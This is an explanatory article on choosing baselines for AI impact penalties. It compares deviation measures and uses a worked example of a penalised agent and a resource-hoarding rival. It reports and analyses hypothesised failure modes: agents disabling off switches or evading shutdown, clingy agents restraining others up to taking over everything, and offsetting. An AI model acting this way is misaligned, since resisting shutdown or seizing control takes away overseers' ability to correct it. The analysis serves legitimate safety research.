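# Impact-measure baselines when other agents are already acquiring resources

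## What an impact penalty measures, and why the baseline matters

An impact penalty reduces an AI agent's reward in proportion to how much the agent has changed the world. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can under a reward function written by its designers. To measure the agent's impact, designers need a baseline, which is a description of how the world would look without the change. Choosing a baseline is fairly easy when only the agent is changing the world, but much harder when other agents, human or artificial, are changing it too, especially if they are gathering resources that the penalised agent could either leave to them or try to keep from them.

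### Why designers turned to low impact

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that must move a box across a room. A vase of water stands in the way, and if the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. The designer can penalize breaking the vase, but the robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and the designer may not be able to identify every such disruption in advance. A reward function that covers only the box gives everything else in the room a value of zero, so the robot will accept a great deal of damage for a slight gain on its task.

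*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) considers much more powerful systems. An AI with the goal of filtering spam could achieve it by shutting down the internet. A designer who forbids the AI from killing people soon has to forbid it from imprisoning them or making them unhappy too, and the list has to grow as the system becomes more capable. Armstrong and Levinstein proposed instead to require that the AI change the world very little, whatever its goal.

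The usual argument for using a general aversion to change instead of the list is that people have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves, so an arbitrary disturbance is more likely to hurt than to help. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) expresses this by splitting the ideal reward into two parts. One covers the task, which the designer understands well, and the other covers how the agent should behave towards everything else. A penalty on large changes is a coarse approximation of the second part.

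The difficulty of writing the list has not gone away with newer systems. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a test of eleven language models, among them GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The models made changes that the user had not authorised in 15.2% of all runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Many of these cases came from ambiguous requests, where the model should have asked a question first; on the unambiguous tasks the figure for successful runs was 4.1%. To obtain any of these numbers, the researchers had to specify for each task which objects the model could edit, which fields it could change and whom it could notify. That is practicable for 201 test tasks and hardly so for an agent at large in the world. A collection of user complaints about agents damaging files, in *Don't Let AI Agents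 YOLO Your Files* (2026), points the same way: 42% of the reports involved harm outside the project on which the agent was working. (Since every item in the collection is a report of harm, the figure is no guide to how often agents cause it.)

Researchers call unwanted changes of this kind side effects. On the podcast AXRP, DeepMind researcher Victoria Krakovna defined a side effect as an impact on the environment that is unnecessary for achieving the agent's objective. The labelling rules in *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a test of coding agents, include nearly the same criterion, that a careful and competent agent could have completed the task without the outcome. Neither definition gives an agent a quantity it can calculate, and the impact penalty is an attempt to supply one.

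### The penalty and its weight

The standard form comes from Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. At each time step $t$ the agent receives

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world, $a_t$ is the agent's action, and $r$ is the ordinary task reward. The action leads to state $s_{t+1}$, and $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state at the same moment. The deviation measure $d$ expresses the difference between these two states as a number, and the penalty weight $\beta$ sets how much task reward the agent loses per unit of deviation. Armstrong and Levinstein's earlier formula, $U = u - \mu R$, has the same form, with $u$ for the goal, $R$ for the impact and $\mu$ for the weight.

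Krakovna and colleagues explain the weight with two examples. In one, an agent has to cross a room quickly and a vase stands on the shortest path. In the other, an agent has to make an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. Both agents would by default do something irreversible, but only the first could avoid this and still do its job. Suppose, for illustration, that a broken vase and broken eggs each count as a deviation of 1, that the detour around the vase reduces reward by 0.5, and that an omelette earns 10. With any weight between 0.5 and 10, the first agent walks around the vase and the second still breaks the eggs. A hard constraint cannot make this distinction, because a rule that the agent must never make the starting state unreachable would forbid the omelette however much reward it earned.

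The penalty's weight can therefore be too high or too low. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) tested a penalised agent in small grid-shaped simulations where reaching a goal square earned a reward of 1 and ended the episode. They scaled the penalty so that ending the episode incurred a penalty of 1 before weighting. Reaching the goal was then worth $1 - \beta$, where $\beta$ is the weight, and with a weight above 1 the agent never went there. As the weight shrank towards zero, the side effects came back. Armstrong and Levinstein had noticed a related danger: if the task reward has no upper limit, an agent may accept an enormous penalty in exchange for an even larger gain. They recommended a bounded goal whose maximum is not too difficult to approach, and an unbounded penalty.

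Even a penalty aimed at one known harm can reduce useful activity. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents granted favours that could damage the work of an absent team. A penalty on the damaging favours cut the rate of harm among risky favours from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the share of favours the agents granted also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%. A general impact penalty has to work when the harm isn't known in advance, so the choice of deviation measure matters a good deal.

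### Relative reachability and attainable utility

An obvious way to measure deviation is to ask whether the agent could still get back to the baseline state. The trouble is that every irreversible act then scores the same, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability instead, which counts how many states have become harder to reach than they would be from the baseline:

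$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big)$$

$S$ is the set of all states, and $R(x; y)$ is the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$. In the simplest version, for a deterministic world, reachability is 1 if the agent can get from $x$ to $y$ and 0 otherwise. In the discounted version, reachability decreases with each step needed to get from $x$ to $y$, so a broken vase that the agent could repair with effort still counts as a partial loss.

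For example, suppose an agent can stand on the left or right of a room with two vases, each either intact or broken beyond repair. There are eight possible states, and the agent can reach all of them from a baseline with both vases intact. After it breaks one vase, it can reach only four, so the deviation is 4/8, or 0.5. After it breaks both, it can reach only two, so the deviation is 0.75. Under the simpler test of whether the agent can return to the baseline, both cases would score the maximum of 1, so an agent that had broken one vase would have no reason to spare the other.

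Attainable utility, the measure of Turner and colleagues, replaces states with goals. The designer picks a set of $N$ auxiliary reward functions, which are goals that the agent is not pursuing but could pursue, and compares how well it could do on each:

$$d_{AU}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big| V_i(s'_t) - V_i(s_t) \big|$$

$V_i(s)$ is the most reward the agent could collect from state $s$ if it pursued auxiliary goal $i$. The goals need not resemble anything people care about. Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random and found that five were enough to discourage side effects in their simulations. They took this as a sign that the ability to achieve one goal usually correlates with the ability to achieve many others. Their simulations were tiny grids containing a crate, a vase or a single person, and the result may not carry over to more complex environments.

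The two formulas also treat gains differently. Relative reachability, as written, keeps only the positive part of each difference, so it penalizes the agent for options it has lost but not for options it has gained. Attainable utility takes the absolute value, so it penalizes both. Krakovna and colleagues point out that designers can make this choice separately from the choice between states and goals. A version of attainable utility could penalize only losses, and a version of relative reachability could penalize gains too.

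Turner and colleagues defend penalising an agent for becoming more able with the example of an agent that expects its operators to shut it down if it does nothing. If the agent hides from them, it keeps many abilities that shutdown would have removed. Compared with doing nothing, it has only gained abilities, so a loss-only penalty does not apply. Krakovna and colleagues observed this in a simulation with an off switch. With a baseline in which the agent does nothing, the loss-only versions of both measures led the agent to disable the switch, and the all-change versions did not. However, the all-change versions also discourage improvements that the designer would welcome.

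This choice matters for resources because an agent that acquires them can usually do more. In their review *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) credit attainable utility with giving an agent a reason not to amass power. They also observe that both measures are indexical, meaning that each compares what the penalised agent itself could do. When another agent gains resources, neither measure changes unless the gain alters what the penalised agent could reach or achieve.

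Whoever writes the deviation measure $d$ has to decide which changes matter. Krakovna said on AXRP that a measure with no information about human preferences probably cannot be useful. She mentioned Stuart Armstrong's example of a robot that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool, which people might mind only if the bucket held some special kind of water.

### What the baseline is for

Most of the literature uses one of three baselines. The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent was switched on. The initial inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had taken all its earlier actions but done nothing in place of its latest one. "Doing nothing" means taking a noop, an action with the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. Armstrong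 and Levinstein's baseline, a world in which nobody ever succeeded in turning the AI on, is close to the initial inaction baseline. The two differ slightly because, as Lindner and colleagues note, an idle machine can influence its surroundings just by being present.

A baseline is meant to filter out changes the agent did not cause. If a vase breaks in both the real world and the baseline, the agent is not penalized. If it breaks only in the real world, the breakage counts as the agent's effect. Amodei and colleagues recognized early on that an agent penalized for any distance from the initial state will resist every source of change, including the actions of other agents. Later writers call this interference, meaning that the agent prevents changes that other agents or natural processes would have made. The two inaction baselines are attempts to avoid interference. The initial inaction baseline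 can encourage offsetting, where the agent undoes the effects of its own earlier actions. The stepwise inaction baseline needs inaction rollouts, which are forecasts of what follows if the agent does nothing from then on, to catch delayed effects.

Turner and colleagues interpret each baseline as an assumption about how the world comes to be in a good state. With the starting-state baseline, the designer assumes that the world was already in good order when the agent arrived. With initial inaction, the designer trusts the processes already under way at that moment. With the stepwise baseline, the designer assumes that those processes, including the people in them, keep adjusting to what the agent does. Choosing a baseline therefore also means taking a view of everyone else in the environment and whether their activity is worth preserving.

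The filter matters only when something besides the agent changes the world. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' simulations, the agent pushes a box around an otherwise motionless room, so the starting-state and initial inaction baselines are the same state. The stepwise baseline differs from them once the agent has moved anything, because it begins from the state just before the latest action. Some recent theory stays close to this motionless case. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) uses a form of attainable utility as the low-impact component of an agent that accepts correction and shutdown. It defines inaction as an act that leaves the world exactly as it is, which means that nobody else takes anything while the agent waits.

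By contrast, the model in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) has a separate rule for how the world develops if nobody deploys the agent, which can include continued human activity. The paper uses this baseline to judge whether deploying an agent did harm, not to build a penalty. But the same question arises as in designing a penalty, because a world without the agent may still contain other agents with their own plans.

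### A shared pool and a rival

A small invented example makes it possible to compare the baselines on equal terms. Its numbers are illustrative and come from no published experiment.

A pool holds 10 free units of some resource, which could be computing time, land or money. Two parties have access to it. One is a rival that bears no impact penalty, and the other is the agent, which does. Each time step runs as follows:

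1. The rival takes one unit, if any are left and nothing stops it.
2. The agent then does one of three things. It waits, which is its noop; it takes one unit for itself; or it builds a fence that stops the rival for good.

The fence uses up no units. The rival moves first in each step, so a fence protects the pool from the step after the agent builds it. Until then, the rival takes its unit every step, whatever else the agent does.

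The simple deviation measure is the difference in free units. After both parties have moved, let $F$ be the number of units still free in the actual world and $F'$ the number free in the baseline. The all-change version is $d = |F - F'|$. The loss-only version, $d = \max(F' - F, 0)$, counts a shortfall and ignores a surplus. Both omit much that relative reachability or attainable utility might pick up, such as who holds the units that have left the pool and what the holder could do with them. The example also leaves the agent's task reward open, to show the effect of the penalty by itself first.

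If the agent waits, the rival keeps accumulating until the pool is empty, and a designer who wanted a cautious system may find that it let a less cautious one take everything. If it builds the fence, it permanently ends another party's access to a shared resource on its own initiative, which is the sort of drastic step that people proposed impact penalties to prevent. If it takes units itself, it keeps some of them from the rival but becomes another party that accumulates. The question is whether a low-impact agent must either permit the rival's accumulation or take a high-impact action against it, and how far the answer depends on the baseline its designer chose.

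## Measuring against the world as it was at the start

The starting-state baseline, the world as it was at switch-on, is the simplest of the three. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) note in *SafeLife 1.0* that it requires no computation, whereas an inaction baseline requires simulating the world without the agent. Krakovna, posting as Vika (2020), adds in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* that it avoids the choice between penalizing delayed effects and preventing unwanted offsetting. Its drawback is that it gives the agent an incentive to interfere as soon as something else changes the world.

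### Why the agent pays for what others do

With this baseline, the agent loses $\beta \cdot d(s_{t+1}; s_0)$ at every step. The penalty depends only on the present and starting states, not on how the world got from one to the other. If another agent makes a change that adds 1 to the deviation, the penalized agent loses an extra $\beta$ at that step and at each later step while the change lasts.

If the agent can't affect the change, it loses the same amount whichever action it takes, so the loss doesn't affect its choice. But if one of its actions would prevent the change, that action saves $\beta$ per step, the same amount the agent would save by not making such a change itself. It will therefore prevent the change whenever the saving is larger than the task reward it gives up.

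Natural processes have the same effect, as in Turner and colleagues' example of a clock's moving hands. The agent's penalty for such changes also depends on how the designer describes the world. Amodei and colleagues observe that a spinning fan could count either as constant or as constantly changing.

### The sushi experiment

Krakovna and colleagues built a small grid environment called Sushi to test for interference. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi one square to the right after each of the agent's actions, and a hungry human eats the dish if it reaches the end. The agent earns a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square, which ends the episode, and there is no penalty for moving. Stepping into the dish's square knocks the dish off the belt, but the agent can reach the goal in the same number of steps without doing so. The designer wants the agent to leave the dish alone.

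The agents learned by tabular Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action leads to in each state. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, with no random exploration in the last 1,000. For each penalty, the researchers tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that performed best. They averaged the results over 20 runs with different random seeds and scaled them so that 1 is the best possible performance and 0 means the agent removed the dish.

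An agent with no penalty scored 0.8, since it left the dish alone most of the time. With the starting-state baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility both scored 0. Both scored close to 1 with either inaction baseline, and it made little difference whether they penalized all changes or only losses. The scores of 0 were therefore due to the baseline. Relative reachability fails with the starting-state baseline because once the human has eaten, no state with an intact dish can be reached, whereas a dish beside the belt keeps some of those states reachable.

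A smaller penalty weight could not have helped, because both ways of reaching the goal earn the same reward and even a tiny penalty decides between them. For the same reason, the experiment shows the direction of the incentive but not how much task reward an agent would give up to keep the human from eating.

The plain unreachability measure, which checks only whether the agent can get back to the baseline state, did not cause interference. In Sushi the agent can never return to the starting state, so the deviation is always at its maximum of 1. Because the penalty is constant, the agent acts much as it would without one. But unreachability gives all irreversible changes the same score, so it failed the box-pushing test with every baseline.

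Turner and colleagues found the same fault when the agent plans ahead with a perfect model of its surroundings instead of learning from experience. In their test, a pallet moves towards a human, and the agent can block it on the way to its goal. Of the seven agents they compared, only the one using attainable utility with the starting-state baseline stopped the pallet.

### A larger world that keeps changing

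Wainwright and Eckersley tried a starting-state penalty in SafeLife, a set of larger grids in which cells live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. Some levels contain spawners, which create new living cells at random. The agent lost a fixed amount of reward for every cell that differed from its starting state, and regained it if it restored the cell. The table gives results for agents whose task was to remove unwanted patterns in levels with spawners. "Disruption" refers to the spawners' own patterns, which were unrelated to the task.

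| Penalty per cell | Share of task completed | Disruption of spawned patterns | Average episode length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.09 | 131 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.91 | 988 |
| 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.87 | 998 |
| 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 1,001 |

Random variation produces a disruption score of about 0.1, so the agent with no penalty had left the spawned patterns mostly undisturbed. A penalty of 0.5 led the agent to destroy nearly all of them, and episodes became more than seven times as long. The agent stopped interfering only at a penalty of 1.5, when it had also nearly stopped doing its task. Wainwright and Eckersley report that, in an otherwise empty region, a penalized agent would destroy the spawners to keep new patterns from appearing.

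The effect did not appear in agents tasked with creating patterns, which left the spawned cells alone at penalties up to 1.0, perhaps because they had less practice in destroying things. In levels where the agent only had to find an exit and could not hold back the changes, a penalty of 0.1 cut the success rate from 64% to 6.7% without reducing side effects. A spawner is an ongoing source of change with no plans of its own, so these results don't cover a competitor that might respond to the agent.

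### The rival at step 5

In the running example, the baseline is a pool of 10 free units at every step. The agent cannot put units back, so the pool never rises above 10. The all-change and loss-only versions of the simple measure therefore give the same figures.

| What the agent does | Free units after step 5 | Deviation at step 5 | Total deviation, steps 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builds the fence at its first move, then waits | 9 | 1 | 5 |
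| Waits throughout | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Takes one unit every step | 0 | 10 | 30 |

The rival takes its first unit before the agent can move, so no policy can bring the deviation below 1. Fencing at once and then waiting keeps it at 1, so the least-penalized policy is the one that stops the rival. The gap between waiting and fencing widens because each step's penalty counts every unit taken so far. Over ten steps, the deviations total 55 for waiting and 10 for fencing. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the agent would give up as much as 4.5 of task reward to build the fence.

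The simple measure doesn't count the fence itself as an impact. Relative reachability would, because a permanent fence makes every unfenced state unreachable. Suppose a state consists of the number of free units and whether there is a fence. Fencing at the first move then makes 11 states unreachable that were reachable at the start. Waiting makes 10 unreachable by step 5, 12 by step 6 and 19 by step 10. Counting the fence as an impact can therefore delay the point at which fencing scores better than waiting, but in this case only by a few steps. Plain unreachability would again be constant, because the agent can never restore the full pool after the rival's first move. That measure would therefore give the agent no reason to build a fence or to leave the remaining units alone.

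### A grabber or a diner

If the rival is a reckless system hoarding computing power, this may look like an advantage of the baseline, because the agent keeps the figure at 9 units without being told that hoarding is dangerous. People do sometimes want an agent to fence something off. In one SafeLife level, the best strategy is to push crates around a spawner, because its patterns would otherwise spoil the agent's work.

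But the figures in the table would be identical if the rival were a family drawing water from a well, or the owner of the pool using its own property. Krakovna and colleagues' experiments contain a close parallel. In their Vase environment, a belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns its reward for taking the vase off. All the starting-state penalties performed well there. In both Vase and Sushi, an object travels towards an irreversible change and the penalty favours stopping it. The designer welcomes this in one case and objects in the other. (Even in Vase the penalty can take little credit, since an agent without one scored 0.98.)

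The protection also depends on when the designer switches the agent on. Suppose the rival had already taken six of the ten units by then, so the baseline is a pool with four free units. If a court orders the rival to return the six, the pool rises to ten, and the all-change version counts a deviation of six. The agent would then gain by obstructing the court, which would protect the rival's hoard. The loss-only version avoids this result, but it would still favour fencing off the remaining four units.

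Lindner and colleagues note that this distinction belongs in the deviation measure, which could in principle count a hoarded unit heavily and a meal not at all. The designer would then have to specify whose consumption is acceptable, which is the sort of list that impact penalties were supposed to make unnecessary. In the discussion of her post, Vika similarly says of baselines that stating what *should* happen, as opposed to what happens by default, usually takes human input specific to the environment. Fencing out everyone doesn't settle the separate question of whether an agent should ever stop a rival.

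### Clinginess

Researchers call this tendency clinginess: the agent stops others from having effects because those effects count toward its own penalty. Clinginess gets worse as the number of other agents grows, because a single action that restrains them all then reduces the penalty more. Suppose there are five pools of 10 units, each with its own rival, and the agent can fence one pool per step. If it waits, the total deviation at step 5 is 25. If it builds a fence at every step, the pools lose 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 units, so the deviation is still 15 and the agent has had no time for anything else. A single action that stopped all five rivals after their first move would leave a deviation of 5. That is 20 less than if the agent waited, whereas stopping the one rival in the original example reduces the deviation by 4.

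A commenter on *Worrying about the Vase* (2018), a proposal to penalize every kind of change outside an approved list, suggested that a clingy AI might want to take over its entire light cone, the region of space and time it could ever affect, to install impact-reducing measures everywhere. The commenter called clinginess the most damning of the proposal's known failures, because a safeguard added to an AI that already has good goals should not give it bad ones. This safeguard, the commenter argued, would create an AI that tries to reduce the impact of everything in the universe. The proposal's author conceded that a clingy agent might cure people of cancer and then put them in stasis to stop them from breaking things later.

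Seizing control of everything would itself be an enormous change from the starting state, and a reasonable deviation measure would penalize it, so there is good reason to doubt that every clingy agent would go that far. This argument is weaker with a starting-state baseline than it might be with others, because the world drifts further from its starting state the longer people are free to act. The penalty for leaving them alone keeps growing, while the penalty for a precaution that freezes everything stays roughly level, as the count of unreachable states did for the fence. Still, the evidence for clinginess comes from small simulations, and the light-cone scenario is an extrapolation from the incentive.

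In the same discussion, another commenter suggested penalizing only changes that the agent caused and that would not have happened by default. The author doubted that a simple version would be enough, since people also react to what the agent does. Attempts to account for those reactions run into scapegoating, where the agent gets others to produce the effect.

### Comparing with the current state

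A variant updates the baseline at every step, so that the agent compares the outcome of its action with the world as it is now. In a comment on Vika's post, adamShimi raised this idea while discussing a self-driving car that will hit a pedestrian unless it brakes. Killing someone is a much bigger change from the present than braking is, so the car should brake.

In the running example, the baseline becomes the number of free units at the end of the previous step. The agent is now penalized for each lost unit once instead of at every later step. Waiting gives a deviation of 1 at step 5 and a total of 10 by the time the pool is empty. Fencing at the first move gives a deviation of 1 at that step and 0 afterward. Over ten steps, the advantage of fencing shrinks from 45 to 9 but remains, because the rival's latest unit still counts against the agent.

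Turner replied that he liked this baseline a lot and often came back to it, but that it seemed to create a strong incentive to avoid shutdown. adamShimi had expected the opposite, since accepting shutdown was surely the least disruptive thing an agent could do. Turner's explanation is based on attainable utility. The agent is currently running and able to avoid shutdown, so it could achieve a good deal on each of its auxiliary goals, but once it is off it can achieve nothing on any of them. If it could now collect 10 on each goal, accepting shutdown is a deviation of 10, while evading the operators might be a deviation of almost 0. The agent has the same reason to prevent shutdown as to fence off the pool, because both stop somebody else from changing the world.

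Experiments with the starting-state baseline, which also treats a running agent as the reference point, give mixed support to Turner's objection. Turner and colleagues' agent disabled its off switch unless the penalty weight was above 1, which was too high for the agent to pursue its goal at all. In the same environment, none of Krakovna and colleagues' starting-state penalties led the agent to disable the switch, and they thought this was probably because disabling it is irreversible. Neither team tested the current-state baseline, so Turner's objection to it rests on argument alone.

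## Measuring against a world where the agent never acted

Unlike the starting state, the initial inaction baseline changes over time, because it includes whatever other agents would have done. In the Sushi environment, the human eats the dish in the baseline too, so the agent can't reduce its penalty by taking the dish away. How well this baseline works among several agents depends partly on how inaction is defined.

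### Never switched on, or switched on and idle

In Armstrong and Levinstein's version of this baseline, the AI never turns on. They imagine sending the activation signal along a wire through something, such as an unstable gas, that has a tiny chance of blocking it. If $X$ is the event that the signal gets through, the AI compares the world it expects given $X$ with the world it would expect given $\neg X$. The comparison requires a nonzero chance that the AI stays off, but designers can make that chance as small as they like, because a probability conditional on $\neg X$ doesn't depend on how likely $\neg X$ is.

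In the version Krakovna and colleagues used for their experiments, the agent is present from the start and takes the noop action at every step. This is easy to simulate if the environment has a noop. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) note in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* that without a noop, it is not obvious how to write "switched off" as a policy.

The two versions give different baselines when others react to the agent's presence. Suppose the rival in the running example is wary of the agent and takes nothing while a working machine stands beside the pool. At step 5, the pool has 10 free units in the idle-agent baseline and 5 in the never-switched-on baseline. An agent that only waits deviates by 0 from the first but, if the measure counts all changes, by 5 from the second. Under the second baseline, the agent would be penalized merely for having scared off the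 rival, and could reduce that penalty by persuading the rival that it was harmless.

Developers react too. If they switch on an expensive system and it does nothing, they will probably conclude that the design has failed and build another one. Armstrong and Levinstein note a similar problem with their own version, where people will likely try again if the signal fails to get through. In either case, the baseline is no longer a world without a working AI. Suppose a replacement arrives at step 3 and takes one unit per step alongside the rival. The baseline then has 2 free units at step 5 instead of 5, and the original agent could take 3 units without deviating from it. If the replacement also has an inaction baseline, its behaviour depends on what the developers would do if *it* stayed idle, and so on with no obvious end. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest preventing the AI from taking later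 attempts into account. That amounts to comparing the real world with an artificial one in which people abandon the project after the first failure.

Armstrong and Levinstein also recommend sealing the AI in a box so that people outside can't tell whether it is running. This keeps the two worlds alike, so that any visible difference comes from the AI's decisions and not from its existence. The precaution is hard to combine with useful work, and an agent working next to a rival could hardly hide its presence. They point out that news that an AI had done something could by itself affect economic policy or the later development of AI, in which case the AI might have no low-impact action available except doing nothing.

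### The rival becomes part of the default

In the running example, the rival normally takes one unit at every step whether or not the agent is there, so both versions give the same baseline of $10 - t$ free units after step $t$, until the pool is empty.

| What the agent does | Free units after step 5 | Free units in the baseline | All-change deviation | Loss-only deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
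| Waits throughout | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Builds the fence at its first move, then waits | 9 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Takes two units | 3 | 5 | 2 | 2 |

An agent that waits matches the baseline, so it incurs no penalty while the rival empties the pool. If the agent instead builds a fence at its first move, the all-change measure gives a deviation of $t - 1$ at step $t$, because the actual pool stays at 9 units while the baseline pool shrinks. The deviation reaches 9 at step 10, when the rival would have taken everything, and stays there. If the agent is penalized at every step, the deviations for the first ten steps add up to 45. The penalty for stopping the rival grows with the amount the rival would have taken.

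Fencing reduced the ten-step total by 45 with the starting-state baseline, but here it raises the total by 45. At a penalty weight of 0.1, an agent that would have given up 4.5 of task reward to build the fence now has to gain 4.5 for the fence to be worth building. The agent also has a reason to delay, because a fence built at step 5 produces a total of only 15 by step 10, though it saves five units instead of nine.

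These figures depend on penalizing a surplus. Under the loss-only measure the fence incurs no penalty, so even a tiny task reward for fencing would be enough for the agent to build it. Under relative reachability, the penalty is greatest when the fence goes up and then shrinks. If a state again consists of the number of free units and whether there is a fence, a permanent fence cuts the agent off from every unfenced state that is still reachable from the baseline. There are ten of these states at step 1, six at step 5 and one at step 10, because the rival's consumption gradually makes the others unreachable from the baseline too.

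This baseline requires the agent to know how many steps have passed since the start, which standard learning methods don't track. Vika suggests that designers could instead apply a single penalty at the start, by comparing a forecast of the agent's whole plan with a forecast of inaction. With a ten-step forecast, the fence would be penalized once for a deviation of 9, instead of repeatedly for deviations that add up to 45.

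Krakovna and colleagues formally explain why this baseline avoids interference. By their definition, a penalty or bonus creates an incentive to interfere if, with the task reward set to zero, the agent could do better than by following the baseline policy. Their method rewards the agent for remaining able to reach possible future goals, but only to the extent that a hypothetical second agent could also reach them from the baseline state. They prove that this creates no incentive to interfere in a deterministic environment. In the running example, no policy can beat waiting when there is no task reward, because waiting gives a deviation of 0, the lowest possible.

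They tested the method in Sushi. The agent interfered with the dish once per episode on average without the baseline, and never with it. When a small neural network estimated the value of future goals, the averages were 0.64 without the baseline and 0.05 with it. The agent predicted the baseline state from its own experience of the noop, and assumed that nothing would change in any state where it hadn't yet tried one. This worked about as well as an exact model in their environments. In the pool example, though, the same assumption would make the rival stand still in the baseline until the agent had watched it act. Until then, the agent would have the same reason to build a fence as under the starting-state baseline.

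Researchers disagree about whether the default also has to be acceptable. Krakovna and colleagues think it doesn't, because bad outcomes that the agent didn't cause are not its side effects. In the comments on her post, Krakovna gave the example that if nobody deploys the agent and someone dies in the meantime, the death is not part of the agent's impact. Lindner and colleagues think a baseline should represent a safe policy, and they point out that inaction sometimes isn't safe. If an agent takes over a moving car from a human driver, doing nothing from the start will probably lead to a crash. Any attempt to prevent the crash counts as a departure from the baseline, and so does any attempt to prevent an empty pool.

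### Offsetting

The default keeps developing after the agent has finished its task, and the agent's own success can count as a deviation from it. In the Vase environment, taking the vase off the belt earns a reward of 50 and the episode lasts 20 steps, but in the baseline the vase breaks. Once the agent has collected its reward, an intact vase can only cost it further penalties, so it may gain by putting the vase back on the belt to break. This is offsetting. Whether Krakovna and colleagues observed it depended on the deviation measure:

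| Deviation measure | Did the agent put the vase back? |
|---|---|
| Unreachability, discounted | Yes |
| Unreachability, undiscounted | No |
| Relative reachability, discounted, losses only | Yes |
| Relative reachability, discounted, all changes | Yes |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, losses only | No |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, all changes | Yes |
| Attainable utility, discounted, losses only | Some of the time |
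| Attainable utility, discounted, all changes | Yes |

The agent offsets when the measure penalizes having moved the vase. Without discounting, a loss-only measure gives no penalty, because an agent with an intact vase can still reach the states where it is broken, so there is nothing to offset. With discounting, it does give a penalty, because the broken-vase states are several steps further away than they are from the baseline. The all-change versions always penalize moving the vase. Krakovna and colleagues thought attainable utility's partial success was probably due to the agent not having finished learning.

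They list undiscounted relative reachability among the measures that work with this baseline, but note that it penalizes only irreversible changes. This is a serious limitation in the rival's case, because if the agent could take its fence down, the loss-only version would give the fence a deviation of 0. The agent would then have no reason to remove the fence or to hesitate before building it. A measure that penalizes all changes discourages the agent from fencing out the rival, and for the same reason encourages it to remove a fence it has already built.

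Suppose the designers pay the agent 5, once, for building a removable fence, and use the simple all-change measure with a weight of 0.1. If the agent builds the fence at its first move and leaves it up, the penalties come to 4.5 over ten steps and another 0.9 at each step after that. By step 11, they exceed the payment. If the agent instead takes the fence down at its second move, the rival starts again at step 3, one unit behind schedule. The deviation is then 1 at each step from 2 to 10 and 0 afterwards, so the penalties come to 0.9 in all. The agent keeps 4.1 and the rival gets the whole pool. (The agent could close the one-unit gap sooner by taking that unit itself, since the rival would have taken it anyway.)

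Sometimes the designer wants the agent to offset its own effects. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that has to open the front door to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. In the baseline, the agent never left and the vase is intact, so the agent can avoid a penalty by closing the door. Partly for this reason, they recommend running the baseline from the beginning of the episode instead of restarting it at every step.

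Lindner and colleagues separate good offsetting from bad by asking how an effect relates to the task. If the agent opens a door to get to the store, it should close the door afterwards, because the open door was only a means of getting there. If its task is to rescue a vase, it should leave the vase unbroken, since that was the point of the task. Whether the agent should take down a fence depends on what the fence is for. It should leave the fence up if its job is to protect the pool, but remove it after a repair if the fence was only there to keep the rival out while the repair was under way.

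### Paying for as long as the task stays done

Vika proposes allowing offsetting and using the task reward to prevent the harmful kind. Designers have to specify the task anyway, and that includes keeping it done. In the Vase environment, they would replace the one-time reward with a reward of 1 in every state where the vase is intact and 0 in every other state. If the agent then put the vase back on the belt, it would stop receiving reward when the vase broke.

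This works for the fence if the reward is large enough. At a weight of 0.1, the penalty never exceeds 0.9 per step, so a reward of 1 for every step with the fence in place is enough for the agent to keep it up. With a reward of 0.5, the agent loses a net 0.4 per step from step 10 onward, and in a long enough episode it does better to take the fence down. The designer therefore needs a rough idea of how much the rival would have taken in order to set the reward.

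Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to this repair. First, a completed task can still have harmful consequences, and a reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its work may also be large enough to make it ignore that harm. An agent that earns 1 per step for its fence would leave it up even if the party on the other side were a family in need of water. Second, many tasks have no end point. An agent that trades shares collects reward as it trades, so there is no set of finished states to reward. Third, an agent that still collects rewards after finishing its task has a reason to avoid being switched off. Even after the penalty, the agent with the fence gains at least 0.1 from each further step it stays on.

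Vika offers an alternative for tasks where rewards are rare. Whenever the agent receives a task reward, the baseline restarts from the current state and continues with noops. After the agent is rewarded for the fence, the baseline includes the fence. The baseline pool stays at 9 units, and taking the fence down would count as a deviation. The designer still has to add inaction rollouts at each restart to catch delayed effects.

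Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal graph to show which events cause others. The agent could then undo anything except the consequences of reaching its goal. The proposal covers only tasks with a distinct goal, and somebody has to supply the graph. If the agent and a rival draw on a shared pool of resources, the graph would have to include how the rival responds to being shut out.

### When small actions change everything

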